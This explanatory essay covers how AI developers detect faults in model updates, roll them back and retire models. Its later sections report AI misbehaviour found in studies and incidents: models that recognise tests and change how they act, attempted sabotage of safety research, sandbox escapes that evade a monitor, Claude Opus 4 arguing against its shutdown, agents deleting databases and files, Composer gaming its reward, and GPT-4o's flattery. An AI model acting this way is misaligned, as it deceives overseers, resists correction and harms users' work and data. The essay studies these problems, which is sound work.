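Here x(t) is the number of bad answers found on day t, and k is slightly above the number the operator expects on a normal day. On most normal days x(t) is below k, so the running total S falls towards zero and stops there. When the true rate goes up, the excesses over k accumulate, and the operator investigates once S passes a threshold h.

Suppose graders check 1,000 answers a day and normally find about 20 bad ones. Chance moves that count up or down by four or five on a typical day, so nobody would notice from one day's count that the average had risen to 23. With k set at 21.5 and the threshold h at 30, S climbs by about 1.5 a day after the rise and passes the threshold in roughly three weeks. These settings also produce a false alarm about once every two years. If the rate instead jumps to 8%, graders find around 80 bad answers on the first day, which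 raises S to about 58 and sets off the alarm that day.

Slow drift can be detected, but it takes longer to detect than a sudden change, and someone must have decided beforehand what to measure and what value is normal. Comparing against that value fails if the operator keeps resetting "normal" to last month's average, since each month's drift then becomes part of the standard for the next.

### The Claude faults of August 2025

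Each of these examples has one fault, one steady measure and graders who know what a bad answer is. Anthropic had none of these advantages in August and September 2025, when three overlapping faults made its Claude models worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults were in the infrastructure that ran the models.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's explanation. On 5 August, the company's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window that had not yet launched. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was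 "sticky", so if someone's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

By then two other faults had begun. On 25 August a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words probable, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers. At about the same time, a rewrite of the code that picks each next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The bug sometimes dropped the most probable word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

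Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company began investigating in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing fault began. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

The routing fault began abruptly on a definite date, but that didn't help anyone identify it for more than three weeks, probably because the misrouted requests were mixed in with many more normal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a request normally gets a bad answer 2% of the time and a misrouted one 12% of the time. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises from 2.00% to 2.08%, and detecting the change would take about 490,000 answers each from before and after the fault began. At the peak of 16%, it would take about 1,700 from each period. But if engineers had known which requests were misrouted and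 compared those with the rest, they would have needed only about 100 from each group, even in early August. A sudden change is easy to see only when an observer knows whom it affects and can examine them separately.

Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two. McAllister writes that Anthropic lacked a clear way to link online reports to recent infrastructure changes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates, and together the reports looked like random decline. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude were misrouted.

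Anthropic's own tests did not help much either. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores on standard test sets hardly reflected users' complaints. Privacy rules protected users by restricting engineers' access to conversations not submitted as feedback, but this also kept the evidence out of reach. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

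Afterwards the company developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users, which should catch faults like the routing error. Some outsiders thought this was the wrong emphasis. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and by the company's decision to rely even more on evaluations.

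Much the same thing happened with the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. InfoQ noted that each of the three changes affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, and users described very different symptoms. Anthropic said the API, which programmers use to call the models directly, was unaffected, which suggested that the models' weights were not the cause.

### Models that recognise tests

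The sample sizes above assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is becoming less safe to assume. If it doesn't, grading more test answers only gives a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, which may differ from the rate in use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Its findings appear in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a longer technical report. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

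A model can consider whether it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic that come closer to showing an effect on behavior. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether such choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

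*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on two Claude models in a programming environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Each model was tested with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

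The newer model looks 46 points better than the older one with the line in place, but only 23 points better without it. A fixed reference version would not have exposed the problem, because the two models responded differently to the test. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment for this comparison and called the results very tentative, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact figures.

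Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its results did depend on what it thought the evaluation was testing. Telling it the correct objective moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong one moved them substantially in the other. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

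When a model recognises a test, its results therefore aren't biased in one predictable direction, so a developer can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also examined how well the models could tell an evaluation from deployment. In a later round, Claude Mythos Preview continued an attempt at sabotage in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. UK AISI advised reading those results cautiously, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

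All this makes observation after release more important, because developers can't see how a model behaves with real users and real tasks until then. But observation is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than they had expected. One of AISI's tests asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

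According to 凤凰网, the version used in that test had its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, users were the first to complain publicly about Bing, GPT-4o and Grok because the bad behaviour was in the replies they read. They would be much less likely to notice an agent doing something it shouldn't on a server.

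### When small steps are easier to trace

A problem caused by a large version jump may be easy to notice but hard to diagnose, because many behaviours change at once. The April update to GPT-4o combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial on its own, and the harm may have come from the combination. If combinations count, the short list of possible causes at a version boundary grows quickly, since five changes can be switched on or off in 32 ways.

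If OpenAI had released those changes a week apart, the fault might have been easier to trace, because the complaints could have started right after one of them. That change would have been the obvious one to suspect, even if it did harm only in combination with the earlier ones. But each step would probably have had a smaller effect, so users might not have noticed the flattery increasing, and the outcry that led to the rollback might not have happened.

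A developer can get some of both advantages by releasing small updates, saving every checkpoint and comparing each new one with a fixed reference version. Suppose the comparison reveals a serious fault after 20 updates, and one of them introduced it. Engineers can test the checkpoint after update 10, then the one after update 5 if the fault is present or update 15 if it isn't. By halving the range each time, they find the update that introduced it in at most five tests. Each test takes little work because the fault is either fully there or absent.

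This works only if the updates are separate. Anthropic's faults in 2025 came from distinct changes but overlapped in time and affected different users, so small steps helped little. The search also can't isolate one update as the cause when each of 20 updates has added 0.3 points. The checkpoint after update 10 is then about half as bad as the last one, the checkpoint after update 5 is about a quarter as bad, and removing any single update hardly helps. The engineers would have to look for something all the updates have in common, such as a reward signal.

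## What does restoring an earlier version leave uncorrected?

Restoring the checkpoint from before a faulty update makes the model answer as it used to, but it doesn't undo what the faulty version did while in service, which may have been for days or months. Someone may have taken its advice, an agent may have changed a database, and odd notes may remain in users' accounts. Repairing these effects is separate work and is sometimes impossible.

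### Effects that outlast the faulty version

Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't undo what people have already done on the newer version's advice. If a chatbot praises a reckless business plan on Friday and the user signs a lease on Saturday, the user is still bound by the lease after a rollback on Monday.

People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the help stopped, those people made the same errors on their own. According to a later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people could do the task well unaided and the AI's mistakes were noticeable. That study found that warning people about AI errors reduces how much of the bias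 they pick up. This is a reason to warn users from the start, because a notice that comes with a rollback reaches them after they have learned to make the errors.

Users' delusions can also persist after a rollback. In February 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI rolled back its flattering update to GPT-4o, the founder of the Human Line Project, a victim-support group, said many people were "still in their delusion". The group had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Nobody can say how many of these cases the April update caused, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

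Agents leave effects of a different kind, because they act on files, accounts and other software. Vanlightly describes two accidents in *Remediation*. Replit's coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data. In the other accident, Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder but carried on as if the folder existed. Its commands to move the user's files there deleted them one by one, and it could not recover them.

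Restoring an earlier version of the model would not have recovered anything in either case. Lemkin recovered his data because an earlier state of the database still existed. Vanlightly recommends logging each operation before an agent carries it out, keeping old versions of data, and making backups that the agent can't alter. These measures have to be in place before the accident, and they don't help once the wrong person has read an email.

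Persistent memory can carry a fault into the restored version, as the "refund approved" notes did in the airline example. Old conversations can do the same. If the faulty version flattered people and a user reopens a conversation from the week it was in use, the restored model will continue with those flattering replies in its context.

If each note is labelled with the version that wrote it, the operator can delete everything the faulty version saved. But that would also remove accurate notes from the same days, such as one about a newly mentioned allergy. Checking the notes individually would avoid this, but it would take a lot of work and reduce privacy somewhat.

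A model's replies, and people's reactions to them, can also end up in the training data of later models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. If people rate a flattering model's answers and those ratings stay in the training set, the fault can return in a later version even after a rollback. The developer can prevent this by removing the ratings from that period. It has much less control over replies that users post online. A later model may find them through web search, as Grok 4 did with the "MechaHitler" meme, or learn from them in training.

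### What going back costs

Restoring an earlier checkpoint, even a good one, discards the improvements made since. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the model scored 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 42.2% for Sonnet 4 four months earlier. Going back to Sonnet 4 would lose those 19 points. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* also reports a "substantially improved safety profile" over earlier Claude models, so a rollback could remove one fault and bring back several old ones.

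One team went back from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.0 and found a drawback that no benchmark measures. The original account is a VentureBeat article, *When Claude changed, everything changed*. Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management* discusses it, and The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* summarises it in detail.

The team's system turned plain-English requests into business reports. An analyst might ask for sales in the Northeast from January to March, broken down by city. Claude converted the request into JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. One field described the report, one specified the data service to call, and one held the filters, such as the dates and the region. By mid-2025 the system was producing several hundred reports a month.

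The team had upgraded from Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then to 4.0 without trouble, and Anthropic presented Sonnet 4.5 as a drop-in replacement. But in a meaningful share of responses, Sonnet 4.5 put the filters inside the description and left the filter field empty, so the data service returned sales for all dates or all regions, or an error. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes replied with a clarifying question, which the software could not pass on to anyone.

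Switching the model back was easier than retesting the system's data connections. Between deploying Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, the team had connected the system to more data services and tested those connections with 4.5. It now had to retest them all with 4.0, under time pressure.

The team later traced the fault to its own prompt, which had always lacked an instruction to write the description in ordinary language, without data from the other fields. Earlier models had happened to write it the way the software needed. Adding one sentence to the prompt might have fixed the misplaced filters without a rollback, but the team didn't know this while its reports were going wrong.

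If a team tests new connections only against the new model after an upgrade, it will have more to retest the longer it waits before restoring the earlier one. A team that adds two connections a week would have four more to retest after two weeks and about fifty more after six months. It could avoid retesting them all at once by testing each new connection against both the current model and the fallback, which would roughly double that part of the testing.

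The VentureBeat article recommends a suite of a few hundred automatic checks, each with an input, a property the output must have and a way of scoring it. Engineers can run it on any model, old or new, but it catches only failures that someone has anticipated. Nobody on this team had expected a model to put computer commands in a description.

Users may also have to readjust. In *The User Adaptation Trap*, tianpan argues that people adapt to a faulty version, so withdrawing it disrupts them again. Someone who has learned to add "be critical" to every request to a flattering model may find the restored one needlessly harsh. The post gives little evidence for this, and the April update to GPT-4o was in service for less than a week, so users had little time to form habits. Such habits are more likely with a model that people have used for a year.

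### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours. OpenAI reversed the decision within a day and gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

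In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts on X from the days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One creative professional said losing it without notice was a huge blow to business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what the protesters cared about than of how many users agreed with them.

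Reddit's ChatGPT forum offers a broader sample, though still only of people who chose to post. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 11.3% of posts there in the week after GPT-5's release expressed dissatisfaction with the removal and the loss of control. The reaction also varied by language. In posts from the first 48 hours, *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found expressions of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones.

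For the next six months OpenAI kept GPT-4o but restricted it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a different one. In October Altman said publicly that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

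On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered adjustable warmth and better help with creative work. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was also retiring the model because it had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

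The 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. It probably understates demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o and they had to select it again for every new chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the retirement and some had started building their own versions. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement this time.

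OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days, but removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT took six months from the first attempt. The removal was more drastic, because users lost the model altogether in August, while the April reversal gave them a slightly older GPT-4o. But how long people had used the model also mattered, because by August they had built working routines and something like friendships around it.

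GPT-4o seems to have been popular and harmful for the same reason. The Wall Street Journal traced both effects to the model's tendency to form emotional bonds with users, often by mirroring and encouraging them. One user credited it with talking him out of a suicide attempt. OpenAI could hardly remove the tendency to form such bonds without taking away something that some users felt had helped them.

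Attachment of this kind makes it harder to decide on a correction even when the fault and the remedy are both known. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement, which would make that fault harder to correct.

This does not explain all the opposition, however. Some people had lost a working tool overnight, and Lai found that the removal of choice was closely associated with protests framed around users' rights. By February, users had about two weeks' notice and successor models that OpenAI had adjusted in response to their complaints.

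*The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement schedules and a short period in which both models are available. These measures would probably ease the transition, but the overlap also keeps the harmful model in use, mainly by the people most attached to it, who may be at greatest risk.

### When there is no version to return to

A first release has no earlier version to restore, which was part of Microsoft's difficulty with Bing in 2023. The developer can instead restrict the system, patch it or switch it off. Serious Insights advises organisations that can't pin a model to arrange another fallback in advance, such as a second model, a mode with fewer functions or a handover to a human.

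In other cases a good earlier version exists, but users can no longer access it. OpenAI's assurance that pinned models are stable holds only until the company turns them off. It scheduled seventeen model identifiers to stop working on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). They included the first dated GPT-4o snapshot and six identifiers for fine-tuned models, which customers had trained further for their own purposes. Those customers have until 6 January 2027 to train replacements, after which OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs.

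Other providers retire models at a similar pace. Microsoft's Foundry service is withdrawing 29 between 7 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, and KBY Technologies counts 20 of them with no replacement listed in the schedule (*Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*). Anthropic has now deprecated Sonnet 4.5 itself (way0utwest, *Model Deprecation*, 2026), and it tells customers in its documentation to expect deprecated models to be less reliable.

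Researchers outside OpenAI can't use the later versions of GPT-4o, which are at the centre of the dispute, as a fixed reference because they never had a fixed copy. Programmers could reach the version used in ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026. The company had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model. According to Wu, it never released a corresponding snapshot, and the most recent fixed one dates from November 2024.

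When a model's weights are openly published, the old version remains available to everyone, including people who shouldn't have it. The developer can publish a corrected checkpoint and ask download sites to remove the faulty one, but it can't delete the files from other people's computers or make anyone install the correction. Open weights do protect users from losing a version they rely on, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running it.

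Some supporters of GPT-4o want OpenAI to make this trade. On 7 October 2026 a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that the company publish the retired model's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). BlueBeba complained that OpenAI retired the model as outdated but still considers it valuable enough to lock up forever. Publishing the weights would let people keep the model for as long as they liked, but OpenAI would lose the ability to withdraw a model whose harm it had found hard to contain.

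### Commitments to keep old weights

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise to preserve its models. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

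The promise covers storage, which is cheap. Keeping a model available to the public is expensive, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use that model, and programmers can request access, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same access to other models.

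A model that resists replacement is harder to roll back, even if the developer has saved earlier checkpoints. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and resorted to misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic is trying to train such reactions away. It also preserves model weights, partly in the hope that models will find retirement less concerning if it is not final.

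Keeping a model's weights can be dangerous. *On model weight preservation* imagines an AI with dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or the construction of biological weapons, which Anthropic has to shut down quickly. If Anthropic kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the AI or a related system might copy them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve them. That seems right for an extreme danger, though deletion would prevent researchers from finding out what went wrong, and it would have to include every backup.

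### When a saved version is enough

An old checkpoint is most useful in the first days after a new release, when the servers for the old model may still be running, few customers have built on the new one and few users have grown attached to it. A developer who wants to be able to go back after six months needs the old weights and the prompts, settings and serving code that went with them, and should restore the whole set from time to time to check that it still runs. It must also control the copies in use, and its customers need tests that they can run on the old model at short notice.

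Repairing the effects of a bad version requires records and backups made in advance. If every saved note, training example and agent action is labeled with the version that produced it, staff can list much of what the bad version affected and use backups to undo part of the damage. For advice, they can usually only tell the people who received it, and only if they know who those people are.

Whoever restores an earlier version must also be willing to give up what the new version does better. In April 2025 OpenAI was willing to give up only some of the new version's improvements, and some of the model's flattery remained.

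## How close are today's products to continual updating?

As of December 2026, no leading AI developer has announced a general-purpose model whose weights change from live use without a new release. The closest documented case is Cursor, which has trained models on its users' reactions and released the results as new checkpoints every few hours. Persistent memory already changes how chatbots and agents behave from one session to the next, without changing their weights.

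Social media algorithms, which adjust to each user's interests in real time, are a rough example of continuous learning outside chatbots, according to Transformer. For large language models, continual learning remains an open problem. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named a failure to solve continual learning as part of the answer, though he thought the scenario unlikely.

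### Tay and Grok 4.20

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users soon had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the worst posts came from a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay echo whatever the user typed and involved no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked, but it did not explain in detail how Tay stored what users told it or whether any weights changed while it was online. Tay is therefore weak evidence against training on the public, though people often cite it as a warning.

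xAI's Grok 4.20, which entered beta in February 2026, came with a similar promise. According to Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), the model updates its capabilities weekly from real-world usage, and Musk presented this as a way to keep improving it without full retraining. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting feedback, learning from it and validating the result with A/B tests before the next release. Both are minor news sites, and the weekly changes could have been to the weights, the prompts or the surrounding software. If the cycle did change the weights and ran as Aigazine describes, it was rapid checkpointing, because a test came between the learning and the release.

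### Cursor Tab

Cursor makes an AI code editor. Its Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that the model runs whenever a user types or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. Cursor therefore has a huge amount of data on which suggestions users accept or reject.

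The company trains on them with reinforcement learning, which works like the scoring step in OpenAI's training process. The score is called a reward. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

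This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show nothing when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

In this kind of training, Cursor can calculate a valid update only from suggestions made by the current model. After each update, the existing suggestions come from an older model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next update. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for roughly 30 million requests.

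The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a larger Cursor model that works as an agent, editing files and running commands at a user's request. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments. In March 2026 the company announced that it was also training Composer on live use, a method it calls real-time RL. The main reason, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, is that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer.

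Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model in a simulation can also sometimes work out that the environment is fake, and then tries tricks that might earn a better reward there. Live training avoids this because the environment is real.

Each cycle has five stages:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
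2. Its software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs that checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

The whole process takes about five hours. In the company's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

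The gains in the first two measures are modest, and both measures are probably close to what the reward already encouraged. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had the same weakness. Cursor has some protection because programmers often discover a bad edit when they run the code, while a flattered user may never notice a bad answer. Still, an edit with a hidden security hole can stay in a codebase for years and count as a success.

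The loop is fast, but it still produces checkpoints, which engineers can test, compare and restore if they keep them. Storage shouldn't be much of an obstacle. The main training run for Composer 2 produced a snapshot of about one terabyte every five to fifteen minutes. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that the difference between two snapshots might take up a twentieth of that space. A checkpoint every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. Even if Cursor stored every one in full, they would take up about 1.75 petabytes, which is manageable for a company with tens of thousands of AI chips.

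Drift is a bigger concern. Jackson and colleagues say the gate checks whether the new checkpoint is worse than the previous one, and they mention no fixed reference version. In the earlier example, 20 small updates quadrupled the rate of bad answers. At Composer's fastest pace, 20 updates would take just over four days.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor found two cases in which live training had taught Composer to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. A failed task could earn a negative reward, but a discarded example earned none, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures. The company has not explained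 how it noticed the problem.

In the other case, Composer asked needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it could avoid a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited the shift from editing to asking, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

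Tab's reward also lets the model earn zero by doing nothing. Users lose little when this happens, because they didn't request Tab's suggestions. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants an edit, so the same incentive caused a fault in Composer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models have more opportunities to cheat in live training than in simulation, but that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users who are trying to get something done will object, which makes each attempt "essentially a bug report". This is convincing for broken commands and pointless questions, which annoy people at once. The argument is weaker when users like the fault, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery. Jackson and colleagues say their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

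Both fixes changed the training process, and Cursor doesn't mention restoring an earlier checkpoint in either case. A rollback alone would have helped only briefly, because the old checkpoint would have continued training with the same reward and probably learned the same trick again.

The five-hour interval may not get shorter. Composer's users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour, but Cursor expects agents to take on longer background tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished result. The company is also exploring versions trained for particular organisations, which would give it several lines of checkpoints to test instead of one.

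SpaceX has acquired Cursor since Cursor described this loop; Cursor (2026) announced the acquisition on 14 August. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, renamed the editor Grok Build in the week of 3 December.

The company's newest models look like ordinary versioned releases. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Présentation de Grok 4.7* each describe a longer training run than the one before. Neither mentions training on live use, so the best public evidence on the live loop dates from before the takeover. The loop may still be running, because Composer also had named versions, such as 2 and 2.5, while Cursor was using rapid checkpoints.

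### Memory and skills

Persistent memory is a kind of continual updating already in wide use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes several forms. Memory features, now standard in ChatGPT and Claude, summarise past conversations into a profile of the user. Coding agents load a file of project instructions at the start of each session. "Skills" are folders of instructions and other resources that an agent opens when a task needs them.

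People write many of these files, but an agent with permission to edit them can write its own. Suppose an agent spends an hour discovering that a company's tests fail unless a certain database is running. It saves a skill with the instruction to start the database first. The next day a new session, with the same weights, gets the tests running in a minute. If the agent misunderstood the cause, later sessions will repeat its mistake until someone corrects the file.

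An agent doesn't need detailed feedback to learn in this way. In the experiments in *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights had only their tools and the conversation during a task. They received feedback afterwards, which in its weakest form was a single bit indicating whether the final state of a database was correct. A business gets the same kind of signal when a customer confirms that a problem is solved.

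Memory can change a system faster than Cursor's loop does, and usually without a release gate. But each note normally affects only one user or project, and people can read it. Composer's habit of asking questions was stored in its weights, so there was no written instruction for a developer to find.

### Learning in the weights

Researchers who want models to learn in their weights face one main obstacle, catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, define the goal as low total error across all the tasks a model has met. If L₁ is its error on the first task, L₂ its error on the second and so on, training should find weights θ that minimise

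L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_T(θ).

But a model learning task T often has data only for that task. Training then reduces the last term and can let the others grow. The model may forget its safety training, among other things.

The survey groups the traditional remedies into three families:

| Approach | How it limits forgetting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training | Storage, and privacy if the examples are real |
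| Regularisation | Penalises or blocks changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks | Less freedom to learn the new task |
| Added modules | Freezes the original weights and trains new ones beside them | A growing model, and less sharing between tasks |

Added modules are already in commercial use. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a developer trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for a changed recipe but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The developer can remove the extra weights later, since the original ones are still there.

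Google researchers have proposed more radical designs. Titans, published on December 31, 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. After further training for the test, Titans answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were spread across a million tokens of text.

The researchers followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning and a model called Hope, in which different blocks of weights change at different speeds. Fast blocks take in new information, and slow ones preserve what the model has already learned. In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned from text in its context window lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A version with three levels of memory did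 almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

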